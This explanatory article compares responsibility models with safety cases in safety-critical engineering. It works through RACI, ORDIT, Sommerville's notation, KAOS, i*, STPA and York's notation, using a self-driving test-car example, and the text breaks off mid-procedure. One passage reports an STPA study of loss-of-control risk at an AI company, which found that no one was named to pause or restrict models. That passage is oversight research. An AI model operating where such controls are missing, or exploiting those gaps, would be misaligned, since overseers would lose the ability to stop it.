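# Diagrams of responsibility in safety-critical engineering, and how they compare with safety cases

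## What responsibility models and safety cases are

A responsibility model is a diagram of boxes and arrows that links people, organisations and AI systems to the events they are responsible for. Engineers draw one to find out who has to do what, or who failed to do it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its purpose is to convince a reviewer that the system may go into use. Engineers often draw this argument as boxes and arrows too, but the boxes contain claims and evidence instead of actors and events. Both are used in safety engineering, which covers aircraft, railways, medical devices and, more recently, self-driving cars.

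### Safety-critical systems and the case for their safety

A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm people or the environment. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues give examples that use AI, including driverless cars, inspection drones and software that reads medical images. A hazard is a state of such a system that could lead to harm, such as a car with disabled brakes approaching a pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of a hazard with its severity. In their 2011 handbook chapter *Responsibility Modelling*, Lock, Sommerville and Storer recommend grading both in words such as "low" or "severe", because people without training rarely produce consistent probabilities.

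Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have fixed the bugs they found, improved the design and added controls on how people operate the system. Some risk always remains, so a developer has to show that it is tolerable and that the engineers have reduced it as far as they could. An accident therefore does not by itself prove negligence, and Ryan and colleagues doubt that it is fair to blame a developer who worked diligently to reduce the risk.

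The developer shows this in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats the British defence standard's definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that the system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. A case for a shuttle bus on a fenced campus therefore does not cover the same bus in city traffic. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses the wider term "assurance case" for any argued and evidenced claim that a system will operate as intended, which includes security cases.

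The manufacturer or operator typically writes the safety case. A regulator or independent safety assessor reviews it and may approve the system on the strength of that argument, so much depends on how well they review it. The first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles follow this pattern. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes the draft, reports that the manufacturer must show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that either an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, depending on the jurisdiction. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative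 told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. The captain was responsible for everyone aboard because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, although he held the winter storms responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses into role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility (legal or moral) and capacity-responsibility,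 which is the mental ability to understand and control one's actions.

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) at the University of York rearranged this list for people who analyse real systems. They take capacity for granted, put causation first and list moral responsibility separately. Every statement in their scheme has the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where an actor is a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence.

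Causal responsibility means being a cause of the occurrence, though not necessarily the only or the main one. If a guest leaves a window open and a gust blows in and knocks over a vase, the guest and the gust are both causally responsible. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary member of a set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome. Being causally responsible does not in itself imply blame, but many people hear blame in the word "cause". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of Porter and colleagues' paper, cites NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word at all.

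Role-responsibility is having a task, or a moral or legal duty, that comes with a role. Hart's example is two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. An actor discharges a responsibility by doing what it requires, even if the desired result does not follow. The friend with the maps may read them correctly and still find that a landslide has destroyed the path.

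Legal liability means that an actor can be punished, made to pay compensation or otherwise sanctioned under the law for an occurrence. For example, a homeowner who neglects a loose roof tile may have to pay for the damage if it falls on a neighbour's car. On the York account, liability is backward-looking because there has to be a harm before anyone can be liable for it.

The York papers divide moral responsibility into three grades. Suppose a man leaves his friend's child waiting at the school gate while he finishes a game of cards. The omission is his (attributability), his friend can fairly ask him why he did it (answerability), and because his reasons are poor, he deserves her anger (accountability). If he had instead stopped to help an injured stranger, he would still owe her an explanation but would not deserve blame. Porter and colleagues work with attributability and accountability.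 Ryan and colleagues prefer answerability because they found the language of blame too condemnatory for safety engineering, which depends on staff reporting mistakes without fear.

AI systems appear in this scheme only as causes and as holders of tasks. No legal system treats them as persons, and Porter and colleagues hold that they are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The view that AI systems are not moral agents is a philosophical assumption. It is the prevailing one, though other philosophers base it on a lack of consciousness or understanding. An inquiry into blame or liability therefore has to look beyond the machine to the people and institutions around it.

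All of this concerns what an actor is responsible *for*, which is separate from whom the actor has to answer *to*. A babysitter, for example, is responsible for the children and accountable to their parents. Porter and colleagues leave accountability to someone out of their framework, except where it is implicit, as in a duty of care, which one always owes to somebody. Lock and colleagues include it, and define a responsibility as a duty both to do something and to account for it. The word "accountability" can be confusing because in the moral sense it means deserving blame, while in an office it usually means having to report to someone.

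### The test car

Imagine a company that is trying out a car on public roads. The car has a system that warns of an impending collision, and a safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to step in. It also has automatic emergency braking, and the company decides whether the braking stays on. The car avoids a collision if the company has left automatic emergency braking on, or if the system warns in time and the driver reacts. With B for the braking, W for a timely warning and D for the driver's reaction:

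collision avoided = B or (W and D)

All three fail in the incident. The company has switched the braking off, the warning does not come in time, the driver does not react, and the car crashes.

This invented example resembles the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. It leaves out nearly everything that made that crash hard to analyze, but keeps the unequal roles of the three safeguards. The braking alone is enough to avoid the collision, but if it is off, the warning and the driver must both work. Each safeguard can work or fail, which gives eight combinations, and the car avoids the collision in five of them, four with the braking on and one with it off.

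Before the crash, all three actors have role-responsibilities. The company has to make a sound decision about the braking and the driver has to react, and these roles may carry moral and legal duties, whereas the warning system has only a task to perform. After the crash, the company and the driver may be liable or morally responsible, but the warning system can only be a cause.

### Gaps, many hands and liability sinks

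A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. Suppose the test car's warning came late because its software misjudged an object in a way its developers could not have predicted. Blaming the software makes no sense, and the developers may have lacked the knowledge and control that blame requires. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that such gaps come from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. If they are right, better engineering alone will not close a gap, but clearer concepts might.

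The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible for an outcome when many people each contributed a little to it. Ryan and colleagues trace the idea to Dennis Thompson's 1980 work. For example, the company's decision to switch off the braking may have involved an engineer who asked for it, a manager who signed the form and a safety reviewer who was on leave.

A liability sink is a person, usually the operator nearest the accident, who takes the blame or liability for other people's faults. The safety driver in Tempe is the standard example. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. A liability sink can therefore be partly at fault, and the complaint is that one person carries liability that several should share.

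AI components make these older problems worse. With machine learning, nobody writes down the full rules by which a system tells a cyclist from a shadow, so engineers have no complete specification to test against, and a developer can plausibly claim that an error was unforeseeable. An autonomous system makes ordinary decisions itself but relies on a person to step in when it cannot cope, often with too little time to do much good. That person readily becomes a liability sink. AI supply chains are also long. Ryan and colleagues describe a tool for predicting complications of diabetes that was trained on records from many clinics over many years and built with software tools from many institutions.

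Some writers fear that developers will use this as an excuse to treat bugs as unavoidable. Ryan and colleagues think the excuse is weak in safety engineering, where most regulators already require developers to look for bugs and document the search. They concede that convincing evidence is much harder to produce for a component whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

### Where the two kinds of diagram come from

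Responsibility diagrams were first used to work out what an organisation needs from a new computer system. In *Responsibility modelling as a technique for organisational requirements definition*, Dobson and Strens (1993), who worked in Newcastle, started from the obligations that come with a responsibility. Only people could meet some of these obligations, but those that could be passed to the IT system became its functional requirements. The technique developed alongside ORDIT, a method for eliciting and modelling organisational requirements, which Blyth, Chudge and colleagues (1993) presented the same year in *ORDIT*.

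DIRC, a British research project in which Lancaster University took part, developed the ideas further and produced a book, *Responsibility and Dependable Systems*. At St Andrews, Lock, Sommerville and Storer then applied the diagrams to emergency plans for floods, where several agencies must work together at short notice, and added a way to analyse what could go wrong with each responsibility. In *What's my role?* (2024), the York researchers adapted Lock's notation and combined it with the senses of responsibility that Porter and colleagues had set out. The older diagrams mostly showed operational tasks, such as who does what during a fire. The York versions also include developers, data suppliers, regulators and the AI system itself.

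Safety-case diagrams have a separate origin, also at York. Engineers used to write safety arguments as prose. A member of the York team recalls in Astah's *Visualizing safety cases* that readers complained they could not see the structure or trace a claim to its evidence. The team drew on earlier work on argumentation and in the 1990s produced Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a safety claim into sub-claims and evidence. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis at York gave a step-by-step method for building the diagrams. Users from industry and universities agreed on a common standard between 2007 and 2011. They revised it in 2018 and again in 2021, when they added ways to draw counter-arguments.

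Ryan and colleagues have since proposed that engineers submit responsibility models as evidence in the safety case, so that the reviewer can also check who has to do the work the argument depends on.

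## Choosing a notation for responsibility

Engineers can model responsibility in several notations besides York's, ranging from a table that managers can fill in during a meeting to a specification language with its own logic. The choice matters because few of these notations can show both what an AI system does and who takes the blame when it goes wrong.

### RACI matrices

A RACI matrix is a table with tasks or decisions down the side and roles along the top. If a role has a part in a task, the cell where they meet holds a letter. In *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, Smith and Erwin define R (responsible) as whoever does the work and A (accountable) as the person who answers for it and can veto it. C (consulted) is for people whose advice the team must get before it acts, and I (informed) is for people the team tells afterwards. Several roles can share an R, but Smith and Erwin require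 exactly one A in every row. New Mexico State University's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) relaxes this to "usually" one.

Smith and Erwin recommend charting between ten and twenty-five activities and listing roles instead of names, so that the chart stays valid when people change jobs. The team then reads the chart by row and by column. A row without an R suggests that people are waiting to approve or advise on work that nobody is doing, while a column full of Rs may mean that one person has too much to do. According to the University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024), a role that holds every A can also become a bottleneck.

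The company in the test-car example could fill in a matrix like this:

| Task | Company | Safety driver | Warning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether automatic emergency braking stays on | A, R | I | |
| Warn of an impending collision | A | I | R |
| React to the warning | A | R | |

The company has to make some decisions when it fills in the letters. If it gave the driver both the R and the A in the last row, the driver would be a likely liability sink from the start. Giving software its own column is also a choice, since Smith and Erwin wrote only about individuals, groups and departments. *HADA* (2025), which describes an architecture for automated loan decisions, contains a matrix in which automated services issue the decisions and log the audits, while business managers remain in charge of strategy.

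The matrix does not show how the tasks fit together. Its three rows look equally important, although the three safeguards are not. It has no place for a warning that comes too late, and it does not show to whom the company is accountable. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) surveyed how several disciplines use the word "accountability" and concluded that it is a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone who requests or judges it. A RACI chart names only the person who gives the account. Cranefield and Oren also cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability, so a team should agree on what the A in its chart means.

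Another limit is that a matrix records who was assigned a task, who may not be the person who caused an accident. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) separates the two when it allocates liability, using one type of model descended from RACI and another that traces causes.

### ORDIT

The diagrams in ORDIT, a requirements method from the early 1990s, show to whom each agent is responsible. According to Simpson's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, which surveys the field, Strens and Dobson gave ORDIT three levels. The top level shows agents and their responsibilities, the middle shows the obligations that come with each role, and the bottom shows the activities that agents carry out.

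Much of their work dealt with delegation. They separated functional obligations, which lead to requirements for the system, from organisational obligations, which arise when one agent hands a task to another. For instance, if the test-car company hands the job of watching the road to a driver, it may acquire an obligation to check that the driver is watching.

Strens and Dobson left resources and actions out of ORDIT and recommended separate data and process models for them. Simpson points out that ORDIT therefore cannot express a responsibility that depends on a resource, such as a driver's duty to react to a warning. Dobson, Martin and Sommerville later argued that a role is a set of responsibility relationships, each with a holder and a giver. A family doctor, for example, has a responsibility to treat patients and another to keep the practice's costs down. Drawing the two separately shows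 the conflict between them.

### Sommerville's assignment notation

Ian Sommerville developed these ideas into a graphical notation. His *Models for Responsibility Assignment* distinguishes causal responsibility, which lies with whoever or whatever makes something happen, from consequential responsibility, which lies with whoever gets the blame or credit. Only people, roles and organisations can hold consequential responsibility.

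His terms do not match York's. He uses "causal responsibility" for a job that somebody holds before anything happens, so it is a form of role-responsibility and differs from having caused an accident. His "consequential responsibility" combines legal liability and moral responsibility.

Consequential responsibilities tend to be broad. A security officer may be responsible for "all aspects of building security". Sommerville restates such a responsibility as goals, such as keeping unauthorised people out of controlled areas, and breaks these into sub-goals. The processes under the goals are the causal responsibilities, such as a janitor checking every two hours that the doors are locked. Evidence, such as a log of who came and went, lets somebody judge afterwards whether the officer did what the job required. The blame for a break-in may fall on whoever designed the procedures rather than on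 an officer who followed them.

The diagram has separate symbols for goals, evidence and processes, and a cloud for a responsibility that the modeller has not yet worked out. Agents appear as text, with a person's name in plain letters, a role in angle brackets and an automated system underlined. A circle on the line between an agent and a goal indicates consequential responsibility. A square indicates causal responsibility, and is filled if the agent normally does the job or empty if the agent takes over in exceptional circumstances. A diamond marks the authority, who decides whether the holder has discharged the responsibility and who can give it to someone else if the holder is unavailable.

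Sommerville also describes three ways of sharing a responsibility:

- **Joint:** the agents decide among themselves who does what, like three people who produce a newsletter together.
- **Divided:** the responsibility passes from one agent to another as circumstances change, under rules set by an outside authority. A junior doctor on night duty, for example, must call a more experienced colleague to a case that is too difficult.
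- **Delegated:** one agent hands over part of the job but keeps the consequential responsibility, and usually becomes the authority for the part handed over. A university admissions officer may let a secretary decide on applicants with standard qualifications and keep the unusual ones.

In this notation, the test-car company holds consequential responsibility for the goal of avoiding collisions. Below the goal are three processes: the company sets the braking, the warning system gives warnings, and the safety driver reacts to them. The driver's square is empty because the driver steps in only when something goes wrong. Logs of the warnings and video of the driver could serve as evidence. The modeller also has to find an authority, perhaps a regulator, who judges whether the company has met the goal. The RACI matrix had no place for such an authority.

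Sommerville draws processes as a workflow with branches, so the diagram can show that the warning and the driver matter only if the braking is off. However, it has a symbol only for the job of giving a warning, not for the warning itself, so it cannot show that the driver needed a warning and did not get it in time. The diagram also shows duties rather than events, so it cannot record what each actor did on the day of the crash.

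### The hospital bed study

Sommerville attaches authority to the responsibility, not to the person who holds it. This can produce a chain of authority that differs from the management hierarchy. His main example is a study of how a British hospital managed its beds.

The bed manager had consequential responsibility for finding a bed for every incoming patient. An admissions secretary allocated the beds using a database, which ward nurses updated when a patient left or moved. The database was rarely accurate. The errors did no harm while several beds were free, because it made no difference whether there were five or seven. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager stopped relying on it and phoned the wards, and sometimes walked round the hospital looking for empty beds.

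The nurses had good professional reasons for updating the bed database late. Some updates waited because patients needed attention first, but the nurses held others back on purpose. The hospital often freed beds by postponing planned operations such as knee replacements, and the nurses often knew the patients who would have to wait. They therefore sometimes kept an empty bed off the database until their own patient arrived. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew about this and did not consider it a problem. When she found an empty bed, she discussed with the ward nurses whether to release it.

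The directorate manager, an administrator, was the authority for allocating and releasing beds. The admissions secretary worked under the directorate manager, but the nurses were in a different branch of the hierarchy, under a nursing director with a clinical role. The directorate manager therefore could not order the nurses to put the database before their patients. To find this problem, the modeller has to compare the authority for each responsibility with the management structure, because neither an organisation chart nor a list of tasks would reveal it.

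This is good evidence for drawing authority and line management separately, though it comes from a single hospital. It is weaker evidence that the diagram helps modellers discover problems, because fieldwork, not the diagram, revealed the deliberate delays. Sommerville admits that modellers will rarely have time for such fieldwork, and that people often forget their responsibilities or struggle to describe them when simply asked. He also does not think the hospital should have removed the mismatch. In his view, probably no redesign would have kept the database accurate, and even the administrators recognised that it was often best to defer to clinical judgement.

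### Resources, and doing one's duty without success

Lock, Storer and Sommerville (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis*, use a simpler notation. They define a responsibility as a duty to "achieve, maintain or avoid some given state" within organisational, social and cultural norms. Their diagrams contain responsibilities, agents and resources. The agents are people, organisations or technical systems, and the resources are either physical, such as a piece of equipment, or informational, such as a report or database. Five relations connect them:

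- "responsible for" links an agent to a responsibility;
- "has" allocates a resource to an agent or a responsibility;
- "subordinate to" shows rank;
- "acts as" puts a person in a role, such as Bob in the role of election clerk;
- "association" is a free label for anything else, such as two things that cannot happen at the same time.

Sommerville, Lock and Storer (2012), in *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems*, simplify the symbols so that a modeller can type them. They put angle brackets around agents, square brackets around physical resources and vertical bars around information. An agent can be a system, such as an automated dispatcher for emergency vehicles. They report that this notation scales, and that they have modelled emergency plans of 300 pages. Their model of a flood evacuation in north-west England showed that nobody was responsible for collecting information about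 the evacuees.

Under Lock and colleagues' definition, a doctor who carries out the correct procedures may have discharged the responsibility for a patient's care even though the patient dies. Someone therefore has to judge how the doctor acted, as well as what happened to the patient. Conversely, a safety driver who is looking at a phone has failed to discharge a responsibility, even if the automatic braking stops the car in time.

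Considering resources helps to make this judgement fair. Lock and colleagues distinguish allocating equipment too late from using it too late. The harm may be identical, but a person who received the equipment too late cannot be accountable for failing to use it. In the test car, the warning is a resource that the driver needs. A driver who gets it half a second before the impact is much less accountable for failing to act on it than one who ignores it for five seconds.

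Showing resources on a diagram can also reveal that people depend on the same thing without realising it. Lock and colleagues observed the Scottish elections of 2007, in which machines counted the paper ballots. In earlier elections, party officials had kept their own tallies as a check against corruption, usually accurate to within 5 to 10 per cent. The machines scanned too fast for this, and the officials found out only during the count. A diagram linking the officials and the operators to the machines might have prompted someone to notice the problem earlier. However, Lock and colleagues drew theirs afterwards, when they already knew what had gone wrong.

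The notation is simple, but its single "responsible for" relation does not separate doing a job from taking the blame for it. "Subordinate to" shows rank, but no relation shows who judges a particular responsibility, so a modeller would need a labelled association to draw the hospital's problem. Simpson complains that successive papers used different versions of the notation and never fully formalised it, and he wrote his own formal version.

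### Goal models: KAOS and i*

KAOS and i* also come from requirements engineering, but they start from goals instead of duties. In KAOS, an analyst breaks the whole system's goals into smaller ones and turns these into constraints. One constraint for a library, for example, is that at most one person can have a given copy of a book at a time. The analyst then lists the agents who could enforce each constraint and picks the best allocation, considering workload and reliability. This suits an early stage of design, when the test-car company has not yet decided whether to rely on the braking or the driver. Simpson's main criticism is that the important details appear only in formulas of temporal logic, which describe past, present and future states of the system. Most managers and operators cannot read these formulas.

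Yu developed i* in the 1990s because he thought it inaccurate to treat requirements as serving one set of system-wide goals when the people in an organisation want different things. One kind of i* diagram shows which actors depend on others for goals, tasks and resources. For example, the initiator of a meeting depends on the participants to state their preferred dates and to turn up. Another kind shows each actor's reasons. An analyst can also include "softgoals", desirable qualities such as low effort. The diagrams show who is vulnerable if another actor fails to deliver, as the driver of the test car is if the warning system fails. But an actor can depend on someone who has no duty to help, so an i* diagram does not establish who is responsible.

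Lock and colleagues object that goal models concentrate on what agents have to achieve, and so cannot easily represent a doctor who did everything right but whose patient still died. Sommerville and colleagues add that people find it hard to put their goals into words, that many organisations have no coherent set of goals, and that an individual's real goal may be promotion. By contrast, people find it easy to talk about their responsibilities. The objection that organisations lack a coherent set of goals applies more to KAOS than to i*, which Yu designed for actors whose aims conflict. Sommerville and colleagues concede that they cannot show that responsibility models produce better requirements, and claim only that the models are a good way to start a discussion.

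### STPA control structures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of component failures. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a control structure, look for unsafe control actions and work out what could cause them. The control structure shows controllers, which can be people, organisations or software, above the processes they control. Downward arrows show control actions, such as commands, and upward arrows show feedback.

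The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how to give each controller responsibilities and use these to work out what information it needs. An aircraft's brake controller, for example, is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skidding.

Leveson and Thomas link control to authority but distinguish it from obedience. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, although pilots may disobey an instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots can make air traffic control respond by declaring an emergency, but this does not give pilots authority over air traffic control.

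Omissions have a fixed place in the method. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not provide it, for example if the automatic brakes do not engage on landing;
- the controller provides it when it should not, for example by braking during take-off;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

In the test car's control structure, the company is at the top, the driver and the automatic braking are below it, and the car is at the bottom. The company can switch the automatic braking on or off and give the driver instructions, while the driver and the automatic braking can both stop the car. The warning is feedback, because the warning system has no authority over the driver. The crash involves two unsafe control actions, in which the company switches the automatic braking off for a drive on public roads and the driver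 does not brake. The analysts consider the late warning in the next step, when they look for missing or delayed feedback that could explain why the driver did not brake.

STPA treats omissions more fully than the other notations, but it leaves out blame and compensation. It also does not account for the automatic braking being enough on its own. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so analysts list the driver's failure to brake as unsafe even if the automatic braking is on.

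### STPA applied to AI

Several researchers have applied STPA to AI systems since 2025. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss. He recommends using it alongside the model evaluations and capability thresholds that AI companies already use.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI company that uses its own coding agents. They reconstructed its control structure from published safety frameworks and laws, and checked it with STECA, a related method for early designs. Four control actions had no named controller: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment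 but nobody who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have people in these jobs without saying so publicly. Other analysts might also have drawn a different structure from the same documents. Still, the result shows that a control structure can reveal unassigned responsibilities, as the evacuation diagram did.

STPA is harder to apply to learned behaviour, because its usual steps assume engineered components. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts these steps to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a control policy by trial and error. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the standard categories to a medical robot, and its unsafe control actions include omissions.

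STPA also takes a lot of work. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants mapped the control structures around public-sector algorithms, but the researchers considered the full method too complex for participants and used the maps in their own analysis. Language models may take over some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) sets rules for models that carry out STPA, including one that every safety constraint must identify a responsible controller or actor, so "the braking should be checked" must also state who checks it.

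### Features of each notation

RACI is enough for a company that only needs to settle who does what. Sommerville's authority link is worth adding if the people involved report to different managers. The resources of Lock and colleagues are useful where people rely on an AI system's output. STPA is the best choice if the main worry is that someone will fail to act. None of the seven separates legal liability from moral responsibility, which is a reason to consider York's notation.

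| Notation | Kinds of actor | Senses of responsibility | Omissions | Authority | Resources | Tool support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACI | Roles, groups, departments; sometimes software | Doing the task (R); answering for it (A) | Rows without an R or A | Goes with the A | None | Templates |
| ORDIT | Agents in roles | Duties towards other agents | No special symbol | Giver of the responsibility | In a separate data model | None in Simpson's survey |
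| Sommerville | People, roles, organisations; software for tasks only | Doing the task; taking blame or credit | Goals or processes without a holder | Separate link for each responsibility | Evidence only | Needs a special editor |
| Lock and colleagues | People, organisations and software | One duty, including accounting for it | Responsibilities without an agent; guideword "never" | Rank only | Physical and informational | Desktop and web editors |
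| KAOS | People and systems | Enforcing a constraint | Broken constraints | None | Objects in the model | GRAIL, later Objectiver |
| i* | People, roles and systems | Dependence on others, without a duty | Unmet dependencies | None | Yes | Partial translation for the Alloy checker |
| STPA | People, organisations and software | Tasks of a controller | "Not providing" a control action | Control arrows | Feedback and other information | Language models, experimentally |

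## Drawing a responsibility model step by step

In the York notation, an arrow from an actor to an occurrence stands for the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Each arrow has a label giving the sense of responsibility, which distinguishes legal liability from moral responsibility. *What's my role?* gives the example of an automated driving system that is "(task) role-responsible" for driving while it is switched on. A finished model consists of many such sentences, joined wherever they share an actor, an occurrence or a resource.

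### The symbols

The diagrams show three kinds of actor, each with its own symbol: an AI-based system, an individual person, and an institution such as a manufacturer or regulator. "AI-based system" means the machine without the person using it. Porter and colleagues mention human-AI teams, swarms of AI systems and teams within an institution as possible additions, but they kept to three kinds to make the notation easy to use.

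A rectangle represents an occurrence. In their 2023 preprint, Porter and colleagues illustrate the seven kinds with an imagined medical consultation, in which an AI tool wrongly rates a diabetes patient as being at low risk:

- **Decision\*:** the tool predicts that the risk is low.
- **Action\*:** the tool passes its prediction to a display.
- **Omission\*:** the tool fails to pass the prediction on (this does not happen in the story).
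- **Decision:** the clinician concludes that a heart attack is not imminent.
- **Action:** the clinician carries out an examination.
- **Omission:** the clinician prescribes no drugs for high blood pressure.
- **Consequence:** a heart attack follows six weeks later.

The asterisk marks the outputs and omissions of an AI system. Porter and colleagues admit that the distinction between a decision and an action is blurred. It matters little if a modeller confuses the two when classifying an occurrence, because the same rules apply to both.

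The diagram shows resources, such as warnings, datasets and software libraries, with the flow-chart symbol for a document. An actor may need some resources immediately, such as a car's braking system, and others at some unknown later date, such as a safety policy. A resource can connect two actors who never deal with each other if one produces it and the other uses it.

Four relations connect these symbols:

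- "(type) responsible for" links an actor to an occurrence and names the sense of responsibility.
- "Uses" links an actor to a resource or occurrence. The actor may be able to do the job without it.
- "Subordinate to" shows rank or power.
- "Association" covers any other connection, such as the one between a task and the resource it produces.

The first version of the notation, in *What's my role?*, also had "acts as", for an actor or element that stands in for another. Ryan and colleagues left it out of the current version.

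### Which combinations are valid

Not every actor can be responsible in every sense, or for every kind of occurrence. The York papers allow these combinations:

| Sense of responsibility | AI system | Person | Institution | Kinds of occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | All seven |
| Role-responsibility: task | Yes | Yes | Yes | All seven |
| Role-responsibility: moral duty | No | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | All seven |
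| Role-responsibility: legal duty | No | Yes | Yes | All seven |
| Legal liability, criminal or civil | No | Yes | Yes | Consequences only |
| Moral responsibility | No | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | All seven |

An AI system's task can concern what a person does. When a self-driving car prompts its driver to take over, for example, the car's task is to get the driver to steer. People can also be responsible for starred occurrences. For instance, the engineer who trained the diabetes tool is a cause of its wrong prediction.

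The rule that liability attaches only to consequences is a simplification, because some forms of liability arise from the breach of a duty alone. Porter and colleagues left these forms out.

The preprint lists 81 valid combinations: 42 for role-responsibility, 21 for causal responsibility, 4 for liability and 14 for moral responsibility. The causal count is three kinds of actor times seven kinds of occurrence. The liability count is two kinds of actor times two kinds of liability times one kind of occurrence.

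In 2023 Porter and colleagues assumed that institutions were not moral agents, while noting that philosophers disagree. By 2025 they had reversed this, arguing that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who can choose what they do. If institutions can have moral duties and moral responsibility for all seven kinds of occurrence, as people can, the total rises to 102. In the test car example, the change means that the company, and not only individual employees, can be morally responsible for switching off the braking.

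### Can an AI system be responsible?

The legal exclusion of AI systems reflects current law, and Porter and colleagues report that most legal scholars want to keep it that way. However, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates legal personhood from moral agency, because states and businesses are also legal persons. A legislature could therefore give AI systems legal duties without first deciding whether they have minds.

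The moral exclusion rests on the York view that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Other writers reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to something, and that systems built on the transformer, as most large language models are, cannot do so. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) points out that developers can make a system respond to incentives and can just as easily make it stop, so nobody can assume it is a moral agent.

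Those who disagree think that moral agency depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), they hold that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and normative judgement. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), which bears more directly on York's reason, defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. An AI system with this capacity could choose in a sense that Porter and colleagues deny. On this account, moral responsibility requires moral thought as well as free will, but AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility.

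In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took a middle position, arguing that an artificial system can be a moral agent without being responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* treats this idea as having little use and compares it to calling a fly a moral agent because people swat it. Others want developers to program AI systems to be responsible, but Ryan and colleagues object that nobody knows how to do this in practice.

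York's rule has a drawback. As *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes, denying that AI systems are moral agents leaves a widely recognised responsibility gap for the decisions they make. Naming the AI system as the responsible party would remove the gap from the diagram, but an injured person would still need someone who can pay compensation. The rule is therefore a sensible convention for engineers today, even if the philosophical argument for it is unsettled. If the law or the prevailing view changed, modellers would have to change some entries in the table but could keep the symbols.

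### The procedure

*What's my role?* sets out a procedure for building a model. A team with the relevant specialist knowledge should carry it out. For a medical system, the team might consist of clinicians, machine-learning engineers, safety experts and lawyers.

1. List the main actors, and the resources and occurrences that matter while the system is in use. Include legal duties, and also compliance duties, which come from safety standards and accepted good practice. The law may not require compliance, but an organisation that ignores these standards could still face sanctions.
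2. Trace each item back to development. For a prediction, for instance, ask who trained the model, who supplied the data and who wrote the software tools.
3. Label each relation. A model of a planned system mainly needs tasks, moral duties and legal duties. The team adds causal responsibility, liability and moral responsibility when it analyses an accident, real or imagined.
4. Arrange everything in a diagram. Ryan and colleagues drew separate diagrams for the development and the use of their diabetes tool, because a single one would have been hard to read.
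5. Have the specialists review the diagram, to make sure that it includes every role that affects risk and that each role has an actor. They then revise it as often as necessary.

The second step can reveal an occurrence that nobody is responsible for. The diabetes model in *What's my role?* contains a box for good practice in developing medical AI, but the box has no actor attached because no established guidance existed. By 2025, Ryan and colleagues had assumed that the health regulator was responsible for it.

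### The planned model of the test car

Suppose that the test-car company draws its model before the first drive on public roads. It begins with the warning system and adds one link at a time:

1. The warning system is (task) role-responsible for "watching for collisions*". A task is the only kind of role-responsibility that it can have.
2. "Watching for collisions*" is associated with a resource, the "collision warning*". Drawing the two separately lets the team distinguish a system that never noticed the danger from one that noticed it but failed to sound the alarm.
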